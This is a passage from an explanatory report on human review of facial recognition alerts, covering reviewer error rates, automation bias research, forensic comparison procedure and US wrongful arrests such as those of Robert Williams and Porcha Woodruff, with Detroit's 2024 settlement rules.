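A deployer could not comply with Article 14(5) just by averaging two reviewers' confidence ratings, because a confident "yes" can outweigh a hesitant "no" even though the reviewer who said "no" has not confirmed the match. It could, however, ask both reviewers for a decision and a confidence rating, and refuse to act if both confirm the match with low confidence.

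Another option is to combine a person with a program. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging one examiner's judgments with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' judgments. This result does not apply directly to alerts, because every alert has already scored above the software's threshold, so using the same software's score again would add little information. A program from a different developer could reject some false matches before the two human reviewers saw them.

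### One reviewer and two on the same 19 alerts

The invented example of 19 alerts, 9 true and 10 false, illustrates the effect of requiring two confirmations. Suppose that each reviewer confirms 80% of true matches and wrongly confirms 30% of false ones. These rates are also invented, but realistic. In Carragher and Hancock's experiment, people at first judged 85% of same-person pairs correctly and wrongly accepted 21% of different-person pairs. The rate of wrong acceptances rose to about 30% by the third round.

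One reviewer lets through 3 of the 10 false matches. If two reviewers' errors are unrelated, the chance that both confirm a given false match is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so 0.9 of the 10 get through on average. If their errors tend to coincide, the chance is higher. Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer confirms and *r* the correlation between the two reviewers' answers, where 0 means that the answers are unrelated and 1 that they are always the same. Then:

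chance that both confirm = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both reviewers would confirm a false match if their decisions were independent. The second is the covariance, which is how much the correlation adds to that chance. It equals the correlation times *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a yes-or-no answer. With *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, the chance that both confirm is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, so about 2 of the 10 false matches get through. Once the first reviewer has wrongly confirmed a match, the second does so 65% of the time instead of 30%.

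The same formula with *p* = 0.8 gives the true matches that survive:

| Who must confirm | False matches confirmed, of 10 | True matches confirmed, of 9 | True matches lost | Share of confirmed matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Two, independent | 0.9 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 23% |

If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer prevents about two wrongful stops but also causes between one and two more wanted people to be missed. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the watchlist. Few people would object to it for a list of suspected shoplifters, but a force looking for a kidnapped child might.

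A single reviewer could also let through fewer false matches by being stricter. The standard model of such decisions assumes that the resemblance a reviewer perceives follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for true matches and one for false. Under that model, if the reviewer in the example were strict enough to let through only 2 of the 10 false matches, they would still confirm about 6.2 of the 9 true ones. Two reviewers with correlated errors confirm 6.5, which is hardly better. To let through only 0.9 false matches, the single reviewer would have to be so strict that they confirmed only 4.6 true matches, while two independent reviewers confirm 5.8. So nearly all the benefit of adding a second reviewer, compared with making the first one stricter, comes from the independence of their errors.

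Choosing a better first reviewer may help more than adding a second. If the rates for the selected students in the study by Balsdon and colleagues carried over to these alerts, one such person would confirm 1.3 false matches and 7.0 true ones, fewer false matches and more true ones than the correlated pair. The rates may not carry over, since the students worked from clear passport photographs and judged four candidates at a time. Still, an organisation that can make only one improvement should probably test its reviewers before it assigns two to each match, unless the law already requires two.

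### Look-alikes that fool both reviewers

Two reviewers' errors are not independent, even if the deployer stops them from seeing each other's answers, because both look at the same two faces. White and colleagues found that people consistently rated some pairs of pictures of different people as more alike than some pairs of pictures of the same person. Adding raters did not correct these errors.

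Suppose that 2 of the 10 false matches are close look-alikes, which any reviewer would confirm 90% of the time, and that the other 8 are easier, with a 15% chance each. One reviewer still lets through 3 on average (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.15). Two reviewers let through 1.8 (2 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.0225), twice the 0.9 from the simple calculation. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.43, even though the reviewers never communicate.

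The correlation for reviewers of alerts is unknown, but it is very unlikely to be zero. In Carragher and Hancock's two experiments, different people's ratings of the same pairs correlated at 0.51 to 0.54. That includes agreement on pairs that both people judged correctly, so it overstates how much their mistakes overlap. For pairs showing two different people, Towler and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.37 between examiners and super-recognisers. Neither figure can be used directly in the formula, which needs yes-or-no answers, because converting ratings into such answers usually lowers the correlation.

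Two reviewers who work in different ways may be less likely to make the same mistakes. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners agree with one another more than super-recognisers do. This may be partly because examiners learn similar methods, in which case two of them could make the same mistakes. Accuracy could also explain some of the agreement, since people who are usually right will usually agree. A force that employs both could reasonably try pairing an examiner with a super-recogniser.

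It is also unclear how many of today's false matches look very similar to people. Towler and colleagues found that when two faces belonged to different people, the more similar ten open-source programs rated them, the less similar people tended to find them. If that held for alerts, reviewers would find many false matches easy to reject. But the test had only seven such pairs, and the passport experiment, in which software chose the wrong candidates from a huge database, suggests that many false matches would be hard to reject.

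Adding a third reviewer helps little. In the example with two close look-alikes, it would reduce the false matches confirmed from 1.8 to about 1.5, but it would also reduce the true matches confirmed from 5.8 to 4.6 if reviewers' errors on true matches were independent. Almost all of the remaining false confirmations would come from the two look-alikes, and ruling them out requires information beyond their faces, such as their height or where they were at the time of the crime.

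## Comparing the faces without being led by the software

Even a skilled reviewer may confirm a false match after seeing a high similarity score or a colleague's answer. Forensic examiners follow a procedure that guards against this, but it takes much longer than a live alert allows. Psychologists have measured how much a suggested answer changes people's judgements, and their results help in deciding what to show a reviewer.

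### The forensic procedure

OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard from a US forensic science organisation, describes four steps:

- Analysis: decide whether each image is good enough to compare and which features it shows clearly.
- Comparison: go through the two faces feature by feature, noting similarities and differences.
- Evaluation: weigh those observations and reach an opinion.
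- Verification: have another examiner review the opinion or analyse the images independently.

The comparison covers details as small as ear lobes and nostrils. An overall impression that two faces look alike does not count as a method. ASTM (2026), a standards organisation, publishes a list of features and the terms for describing them. OSAC advises against categories such as "round face" because people apply them differently. It also rules out measuring distances on the photographs, because the camera angle and lens can distort them.

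Examiners should analyse the probe image before they study the candidate's photograph. An examiner who has just looked at a clear mugshot of a man with a crooked nose may see the same nose in a blurred camera image, even if the nose there is only a few grey pixels.

*Forensic Facial Image Comparison* (Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which three border and immigration agencies applied their own versions of this procedure to the same five images. Each agency had a case manager to remove background information about the case, but at two agencies the case manager was also one of the two examiners. The examiners worked independently and answered on a scale from −3 (different people) to +3 (the same person), with 0 for "inconclusive". All six examiners gave +2 to the comparison that showed the same person and −2 to the one that showed different people.

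The examiners agreed less about individual features. In the same-person comparison, three examiners thought that the neck looked different, but they put this down to age and gave it little weight. The exercise cannot show which parts of the procedure matter, because everyone got both answers right. This includes one agency that departed from the recommended order by studying the reference image closely before it analysed the second set of questioned images.

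The exercise did reveal a problem with the scale. Two agencies call +2 "moderate" support and the third calls it "strong" support, so a detective who reads only the words could judge the same finding stronger or weaker depending on which agency wrote the report.

### Half a day or a few seconds

In Denmark, a full comparison takes half a day and follows a double-blind procedure, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*. OSAC calls such a comparison an "examination" if it is meant for court. A "review" is less rigorous and typically gives investigators a lead. An "assessment" is a quick comparison, often made in real time. It often goes undocumented, and a second examiner rarely verifies it.

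Checking a live alert seems to be an assessment in this sense. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act therefore requires a second person for a comparison that one person usually does in forensic work, but it does not give either person more time. An operator with 20 seconds cannot work through the full list of features, but could look at the camera image alone, then open the watchlist photograph and check the two or three features that the camera image shows best. This shortened procedure follows the same logic, but nobody appears to have tested it on live alerts.

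OSAC's guide does not cover face recognition algorithms, so it gives no advice on whether a reviewer should see the similarity score. SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, explains that the patterns these algorithms use do not correspond one-to-one to eyes, noses or mouths. A reviewer therefore cannot check the software's work by looking for the feature that produced the match, and has to make a fresh comparison of the faces.

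Officers under time pressure may not compare the faces independently. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who studied the London police's use of live facial recognition, described a "presumption to intervene". Computer Weekly reports that officers tended to approach the people the system had matched, even when the match was wrong.

### How a suggested answer changes people's judgements

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of a suggested answer on 343 volunteers. Each person rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from either a computer or a human. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information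 about the correct answer.

When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the pairs labelled "same" and 17% of those labelled "different", compared with 19% in the group without labels. When the faces belonged to the same person, the "same" label raised correct acceptances from 66% to 72%. The labels changed how much resemblance people required before answering "same", much as an operator might lower the software's threshold. They did not measurably reduce volunteers' ability to tell matching from non-matching pairs.

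The human label had nearly the same effect as the computer label, changing the rate of wrong acceptances by 8.3 percentage points compared with 8.7, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's. This result is the most relevant evidence for the argument that a second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's answer. However, the volunteers knew nothing about the person behind the label, and a respected colleague or a superior might influence a reviewer more.

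Real software is right much more often than these labels were. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with more realistic systems. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with the software's answer on the screen. They knew to overrule the software when they thought it was wrong. To simulate its errors, Carragher and Hancock used a real program's scores and, in most of the experiments, reversed its least certain answers.

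| Software's own accuracy | What was particular to the test | People alone | People with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | People knew its accuracy | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | They also saw a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | People knew its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | People knew only that it was right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | It made its errors on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
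| 54.8% | People knew its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |

Good software made people more accurate, but never as accurate as the software alone. They accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. Neither the similarity score nor knowing the software's exact accuracy made a statistically significant difference. The last row is mildly reassuring because people did not blindly follow poor software.

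The fifth row is more worrying for a rule that requires human review, because accuracy fell when the software gave the wrong answer even on easy pairs. At least 89% of people had judged each of these pairs correctly without help, so the software's errors on them should be the easiest for a human to catch.

One possible remedy is to make reviewers record an answer before they see the software's. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested this with 129 people in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Each pair of faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final one. When the system was wrong, people gave up correct first answers, and their final answers were less accurate at all three viewing times. The system's answers helped most when people had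 the least time, so time pressure seems to make reviewers rely more on the system.

Bias also seems stronger when the comparison is harder. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Barragan and colleagues in which the software's answer influenced people more when the faces were masked. Blurred camera footage may have a similar effect.

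Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing a short task for a small payment. Research on fingerprint examiners gives little reason to assume that professionals would resist suggestion better. In a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

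### Scores and personal details in a simulated police search

The UK's Forensic Science Regulator uses the term contextual bias for the influence of information other than the evidence under examination. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) compared this bias with the influence of the software's scores. In two simulated searches, 149 people saw a surveillance image of a real suspect alongside three candidates, all of them look-alikes found online and presumably innocent.

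In one search, the three candidates received randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the other two. But the scores had no effect on participants' final choices, which were split about evenly among the three candidates.

In the other search, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Again, the details were random. Of the 84 people who chose somebody, 51% chose the candidate with the similar crimes, 26% the prisoner and 23% the Coast Guard veteran. Many of those who chose the prisoner had probably noticed only the word "prison", since someone in prison at the time could not have committed the robbery.

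These results aren't enough to show that personal details are dangerous and scores are harmless. There was only one search of each kind, all the faces were white in the first and black in the second, and most participants did badly on an attention check. Participants may also have thought that 98 and 84 were both high scores. The clearest result is that, regardless of which information they saw, many participants picked an innocent person when they could have answered "none of them" (74% in the first search and 57% in the second).

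### Designing the review

These experiments support some changes to the review procedure better than others:

| Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hide personal and case details | Details changed people's choices in one simulated search |
| Hide the similarity score | Mixed: scores changed ratings but not choices |
| Shuffle the candidate list | Tested on fingerprints, apparently not on faces |
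| Hide the first reviewer's answer | Labels attributed to a human changed judgements; no direct test on real alerts |
| Record an answer before showing the software's | Tested: people still gave up correct answers |
| Mix in known non-matches | Plausible, apparently untested in face review |
| Allow "cannot tell" | Normal in forensic work; effect on alerts unknown |
| Set a minimum time or image quality | Indirect evidence only |

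Reviewers can compare faces without seeing the case details. They need the two images and perhaps their dates, since people age, but not the suspect's record. Officers in the street do need to know if someone may be violent, and the system can show them this once the reviewers have confirmed the match. In a retrospective search, someone other than the reviewer can check whether a candidate was in prison at the time.

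There is also little reason to show the score, because adding it did not significantly help people in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that software could reveal the score after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and log any change to that decision. Hua and colleagues' results show the weakness of this approach. A deployer that uses it should at least prevent reviewers from changing a rejection to a confirmation after seeing the score.

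The order of a candidate list can mislead people too. In a 2012 experiment that Stewart and Kukucka summarise, Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was correct. Shuffling removes a misleading cue when the software's top candidate is wrong, but it also removes a useful one when that candidate is right, so the examiner has to work through more of the list.

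In a blind review, the second reviewer does not know the first one's answer. If the system forwards only the matches that the first reviewer confirmed, as Utah's procedure does, the second reviewer can infer the answer from receiving the case, even if the software hides it. The system should send every alert to both reviewers, including those that one of them rejects. With 19 alerts a day, the second reviewer would look at 19 pairs instead of about 10.

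Hiding the software's answer is not enough, because a pair of faces appears on the reviewer's screen only if the software matched them, so the reviewer can infer the answer from the alert itself. Adding pairs known to show different people would make that inference less reliable. In Western Australia's trial, 97% of the alerts were correct. If police had added one known non-match for each alert, only about half of the pairs on the screen would have been true matches, and a reviewer would have had more reason to look carefully. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fictitious weapons into luggage scans.

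As in a competence test, software should choose the known non-matches, but only from photographs of people who cannot be the person in the probe image. For a retrospective search, Stewart and Kukucka suggest people who died before the crime. The system must also ensure that nobody is stopped because a reviewer confirmed a test pair. In live use, the tests take time away from real alerts and could make reviewers reject more true matches. A police force should measure both effects before making the tests permanent.

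Reviewers should not be able to recognise the tests. One agency described by Dutot and colleagues entered the exercise into its system as an ordinary case, and its examiners did not know it was a test. The participants recommended presenting tests as routine work, because urgent cases raise more suspicion.

A "cannot tell" button lets reviewers say when an image is too poor to judge. Under a two-person rule, this answer blocks confirmation of the match just as a rejection does, but the deployer can learn something different from it. Many rejections suggest that the software is finding look-alikes, while many "cannot tell" answers suggest that the camera is badly placed. The button will not stop reviewers from guessing, as the many wrong choices in Stewart and Kukucka's searches show.

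A minimum viewing time would prevent instant confirmations, but it would not ensure that reviewers look at the photographs. The results of Hua and colleagues also suggest that ten seconds is not enough to protect people from the software's errors. A minimum image quality is hard to set. The agencies in the 2026 exercise worked from images of roughly 200 by 250 pixels. These showed the nose and jaw well enough to compare, but examiners disagreed about whether they could judge small facial marks. When they later saw sharper originals, all of them said their opinions would not have changed. Requiring reviewers to name the features that are clear enough to compare is probably a better safeguard than requiring a fixed number of pixels.

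### Rejecting correct matches

In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people who had the final say on a mixture of same-person and different-person pairs were, on average, less accurate than the software alone. This seems to support the argument that a reviewer who is less accurate than the software can only make its results worse. However, reviewers of alerts see only the pairs that the software has already called a match, so whether they improve the results depends on how many of those matches are wrong.

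Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who confirms 80% of true matches and 30% of false ones:

| | 19 alerts, 10 of them false | Western Australia's 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| False matches rejected | 7 | about 6 |
| True matches rejected | 1.8 | about 57 |
| True matches lost for each false match caught | 0.26 | 9 |

In the first case, the reviewer is clearly useful. In the second, acting on every alert would be right 97% of the time, while following the reviewer's decisions would be right only about 80% of the time. Real reviewers in Western Australia were probably more willing to confirm matches, since they could see that nearly all the alerts were correct, but they would also have caught fewer errors as a result.

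Accurate software therefore increases the downside of review, but review may still be useful. As with adding a second reviewer, whether the downside is acceptable depends on who is on the watchlist and whether a false match would lead to a short conversation or a wrongful arrest. A deployer can also make rejection less final, for example by letting the operator ask for another frame from the camera before dismissing an alert, because a second image may resolve the doubt.

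People can also improve the results of software that is more accurate than they are, if they judge the faces independently of it. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged the ratings of each of 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, with a program's similarity scores on 84 pairs of faces. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a person who scored 0.855 could still improve the results of a program that scored 0.947. People who scored lower than that usually made the results worse. When the researchers combined the program only with people close enough to it in ability, and otherwise used the program alone, the average score was 0.969.

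Averaging cannot help if the program makes no mistakes, and the real program behind Carragher and Hancock's simulations made none on the 168 pairs in the same test. The range of human ability over which averaging helps will therefore depend on the program and the images, and a police force would have to measure it on its own footage.

Teaching reviewers to distrust the software would not solve the problem. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that a simulated face recognition system improved accuracy more for people who trusted automation more. That trust could be harmful where most alerts are false. The results of Howard and colleagues suggest that a general warning about automation bias, of the kind the AI Act's awareness duty might produce, could make people demand more resemblance before they confirm a match. They would then reject more false matches and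 more true ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

Reviewers need to know how often they accept false matches and how often they reject true ones. Testing them with known non-matches measures only the first kind of error. Police could measure the second by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the camera. If reviewers reject many of these true matches, that is evidence that they are too suspicious.

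## Finding independent evidence before an arrest

Comparing two photographs, however carefully, shows only how alike the faces are. If the software has picked an innocent look-alike, a detective or witness who sees the same face may well make the same mistake. Before an arrest, police need evidence that doesn't depend on facial resemblance. In several wrongful arrests in the United States, they had mainly found more people who agreed with the match.

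### Why a lineup repeats the match

A US photo lineup typically shows a witness the suspect and at least five "fillers", people police know to be innocent. A witness who is guessing will usually pick a filler, so police know the identification is unreliable. This works only if the fillers resemble the culprit about as much as the suspect does.

A photo lineup is unlikely to provide independent evidence when software found the suspect. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), written in support of a Detroit woman's lawsuit, explains that the software picks the suspect from millions of photographs, while an officer picks the fillers by hand. The suspect, guilty or not, will probably resemble the culprit more than any filler does. The brief quotes the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert witness in an earlier Detroit case, who added that dissimilar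 fillers make mistaken identifications more likely. It also cites a New Jersey appeals court, which pointed out in 2023 that if the match is wrong, the actual culprit isn't in the lineup.

Suppose that half of all matches are right, and that a witness picks the culprit from a lineup half the time. The numbers are invented. How much an identification proves then depends on how often witnesses pick an innocent suspect:

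- If they pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time, the chance that an identified suspect is guilty is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91%.
- If the innocent suspect is a look-alike whom they pick 35% of the time, it is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.35) ≈ 59%.

In the second case, the lineup raises the chance of guilt by only nine percentage points. It still has some value because a witness who saw the culprit up close may remember something the camera missed. But police who treat the match and the lineup as independent evidence will greatly overestimate the strength of their case.

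One way to tell whether evidence is independent of a face match is to ask whether it would be likely to implicate an innocent person who looks like the culprit. A witness could easily pick such a person from a lineup, and a detective who looked at their Facebook photos could also be convinced. But they are no more likely than anyone else to have left a fingerprint at the crime scene.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man, reports 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. In others, a police officer confirmed the match by eye. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey after an officer confirmed a false match this way, although Parks had been miles from the crime and had an alibi that police could have checked.

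### Robert Williams's arrest

Williams's was the first of these arrests to become public. The ACLU, which helped represent him, describes the investigation in *Williams v. City of Detroit*:

1. In 2018, a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit.
2. Detroit police took a blurry still from the shop's video and sent it to the Michigan State Police, who ran a face recognition search.
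3. The search returned an expired driving-licence photograph of Williams as a possible match.
4. Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor, who picked him. The contractor had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same poor video.
5. A detective applied for an arrest warrant and left out facts that would have warned the magistrate about both the match and the lineup.
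6. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

The contractor in the fourth step had no memory of the thief to compare with the photographs, so this was not really an eyewitness identification. The contractor was in effect a second reviewer who saw a lineup built around the software's match. Looking at Williams's face again could not have shown anyone that he had been nowhere near the shop.

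The police have said that general policies on technology and identifying suspects applied at the time. The city later settled Williams's lawsuit without admitting liability.

### Three sign-offs and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff

Detroit first responded by adding reviewers. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police said that after Williams's arrest they created a face recognition policy with "three independent sign offs". The current version requires the examiner who finds a lead to corroborate it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all three must sign.

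In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking she had not committed. She was eight months pregnant and getting her children ready for school when police arrested her, and she spent 10 hours in jail, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

The sign-off policy was very probably in force by then. The police say they introduced it after Williams's arrest in 2020, and the court file in Woodruff's lawsuit includes a version of the face recognition directive dated 16 December 2022. It is less clear whether three people signed off on this match, or whether each of them compared the faces before learning what the others thought.

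According to the ACLU's brief, the camera image showed a woman looking to one side, in a hat that hid her forehead, hairline and eyebrows. The search covered a database that had held more than five million arrest photographs some years earlier, and it returned 73 candidates. Woodruff's picture was from 2019. After the search, the investigating officer's only other step before applying for a warrant was to have the victim look at a lineup that included an old photograph of Woodruff, and the victim picked her. The officer realised that she had the wrong woman as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody.

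This case is the closest thing to a real test of whether adding reviewers prevents wrongful arrests, but it is a single failure. Nobody has published how many false matches the three sign-offs stopped, so how often they fail cannot be calculated from this case. The case is consistent with the earlier example, in which each close look-alike would get past all three reviewers 73% of the time.

Better reviewers might have rejected the match or refused to use such a poor image, but they could not have learned from a 2019 photograph that Woodruff was heavily pregnant in 2023. An officer who saw her in person before applying for the warrant would have noticed the pregnancy immediately.

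Woodruff sued the officer. Judge Judith Levy said that the arrest and the time in jail were "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the case in August 2025. She found that the officer did not know the technology was flawed and could not have known that Woodruff was not a legitimate suspect, according to SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*. On that reasoning, an officer who relies on colleagues' approval of a match may not be liable when those colleagues are wrong. A department that wants officers to look for more evidence therefore needs to require it in its own rules.

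In August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public, Detroit Police Chief James White announced that officers would need evidence from outside facial recognition technology that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", as ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports. He also acknowledged that going straight from a match to a lineup could taint the lineup.

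### What the 2024 settlement requires

Williams's settlement made these changes enforceable. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), dated 28 June, includes the agreement and the police directives attached to it. Besides paying Williams $300,000, the city accepted rules for each stage of an investigation:

| Stage | What Detroit police must do |
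|---|---|
| Search | Use still images only, and only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion; reject unsuitable images |
| Lead | Have two examiners and a supervisor sign it |
| Lineup | Have a supervisor confirm that reliable, independent evidence points to the suspect |
| Arrest or warrant request | Establish probable cause by methods other than face recognition; get written approval from two commanding officers |
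| Charge | Give the search forms to the prosecutor if police used face recognition at any point in the investigation |

Detroit police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based solely on a match and a lineup identification. They need "additional independent reliable evidence" and must establish probable cause without the match. Maryland's statute is less clear because it leaves open whether the match can contribute to probable cause. The ACLU of Maryland has urged police there to rule out lineups as independent evidence too. According to the Florida complaint, Indiana already forbids arrests based only on a match and a lineup.

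Detectives must record their independent steps on a form before the two commanders decide. The form has boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint match, phone records, social media records, witness statements and "other". A detective could tick "witness statements" for weak evidence, such as a neighbour who thinks the man in the video looks familiar, and the commanders would have to notice that this is one more opinion about the same face. The form also has no box for evidence that points away from the suspect.

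#### The rules for lineups

Police may not hold a lineup based on a match alone. If they also have independent evidence, they may hold one, but only with a witness who saw the culprit in person, which would have ruled out the contractor in Williams's case. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, because viewing them together encourages a witness to choose whichever face looks most like the culprit. Nobody may tell the witness about the match, and the witness must record how confident they are. Police must record the session on video unless that is impossible.

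The lineup must not include the photograph that the search returned. This rule does little by itself, because a different photograph of a look-alike will probably still resemble the culprit. The requirement for independent evidence matters much more because it reduces the chance that the suspect is merely a look-alike.

#### What the forms must disclose

The search forms must disclose any editing of the probe image and anything about it that could make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. The lead report states that the match is not a positive identification, and that every result will be wrong if the culprit's photograph is not in the database. Police must attach this report to any warrant request that names the matched person.

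The forms must also include the date of the matched photograph and the number and dates of any other photographs of the same person in the database. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the search returned only one, the resemblance may be partly due to the lighting or angle of that picture. In Woodruff's case, a reader who saw the 2019 date would have known to look for a more recent photograph.

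#### Training and enforcement

Detroit had a year to train the detectives and supervisors in precinct units that use face recognition. The training covers how a search works, what makes an image unreliable, and the technology's lower accuracy for people with darker skin. All sworn officers receive annual training on the rules for face recognition and lineups. Breaking the face recognition policy is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal.

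The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and a party that thinks the other has broken it can ask the court to act. Until then, the city may not weaken the protections it added after Williams sued. After that, the civilian Board of Police Commissioners could approve weaker rules.

### The audit of earlier cases

The settlement also required the police department's civil rights division to look for other arrests like Williams's. The division had 180 days, or until about the end of 2024, to examine every case from February 2017 to 10 August 2023 in which a match led to an arrest or a warrant. For each case, it had to determine whether police had used a lineup, whether they had a separate reason for the arrest, and what independent evidence they had. If they had none, the division had to tell the prosecutor.

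The findings do not appear to be public, and the agreement does not require Detroit to publish them or the police to share them with the people they arrested. Someone who pleaded guilty after a false match therefore depends on the prosecutor to pass the information on. This is a serious gap because, as one of Williams's lawyers told the Associated Press, people charged based on a match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty.

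There is little evidence about compliance since then. The police must tell the commissioners each week how many searches they ran and how many leads these produced, but these counts don't show whether the evidence behind an arrest was independent. The Florida complaint's July 2026 list of known wrongful arrests includes three in Detroit, all before the settlement. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since these cases can take years to become public. Police acting for a Maryland force arrested an Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, in June 2021, and her case became public only in April 2026.

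### Two arrests by the Jacksonville police

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, lives in Fort Myers, Florida, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach. In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested him in Fort Myers on a charge of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. The ACLU's complaint presents Dillon's side, and no court has ruled on the facts, but the complaint quotes police notes and the warrant application.

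The image came from a police officer who had photographed a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. Four people then played a part in identifying Dillon:

- Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, who ran or oversaw the search and reported "a 93% match on facial features". According to the complaint, nobody else checked the result, and Walters did not say how many other candidates there were.
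- Officer Scott O'Connell of the Jacksonville Beach police, who led the investigation. Dillon recalls that O'Connell told him on the phone that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was "convinced" it was him.
- The restaurant manager, who picked Dillon from six photographs more than two months after the incident and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been busy working that night.
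- A judge, who signed the warrant.

Only the manager had seen the culprit in person, and her evidence should also have counted against the match. She had told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, which Dillon was unlikely to be because he lived five hours' drive away. O'Connell also asked for a search of automatic number-plate readers, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after it. The cameras could have missed his car, or he could have travelled in someone else's, but the search result and the manager's statement together were a strong reason to keep investigating.

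According to the complaint, the warrant application mentioned none of this and also left out Dillon's denial and the scar that he says runs from his hairline to his nose. The complaint adds that police never asked McDonald's for footage of the man's earlier visits or for its ordering records, although he had apparently ordered through the app or online. Either could have led to the real culprit.

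In the warrant application, the police said that the manager had picked the same man whom Walters had identified using face recognition, as if these were two separate findings. Jacksonville Beach's policy probably allowed this. It required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the match, and O'Connell had compared the pictures himself and had a lineup. The policy's requirements therefore did little to prevent the arrest, because both the human review and the additional evidence could be based on the same face.

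In the other Jacksonville case, a man told the sheriff's office in April 2025 that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. Police searched with an image from the car park and got a match to Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. Richardson's wife says officers told the family it was an 85% match, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The buyer then picked Richardson from a lineup. The news report does not name anyone in the sheriff's office who checked the match.

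Richardson's timecards showed he had been at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away. He spent almost three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, and his wife says the family lost their home and car. A call to his employer before the arrest might have prevented this. When Action News Jax asked what score the police regard as a reliable match, the sheriff's office said it was working on an answer. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported in September on a botched investigation by the same office into another innocent man, identified only as "Nick".

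### The Fargo lawsuit

In the spring of 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo, North Dakota. Police got a match to Angela Lipps of Tennessee. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said the match came from software used by police in neighbouring West Fargo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). Lipps's public defender, Jay Greenwood, told KFGO, a local radio station, that police had compared a video of the woman with Lipps's Facebook pictures and investigated no further.

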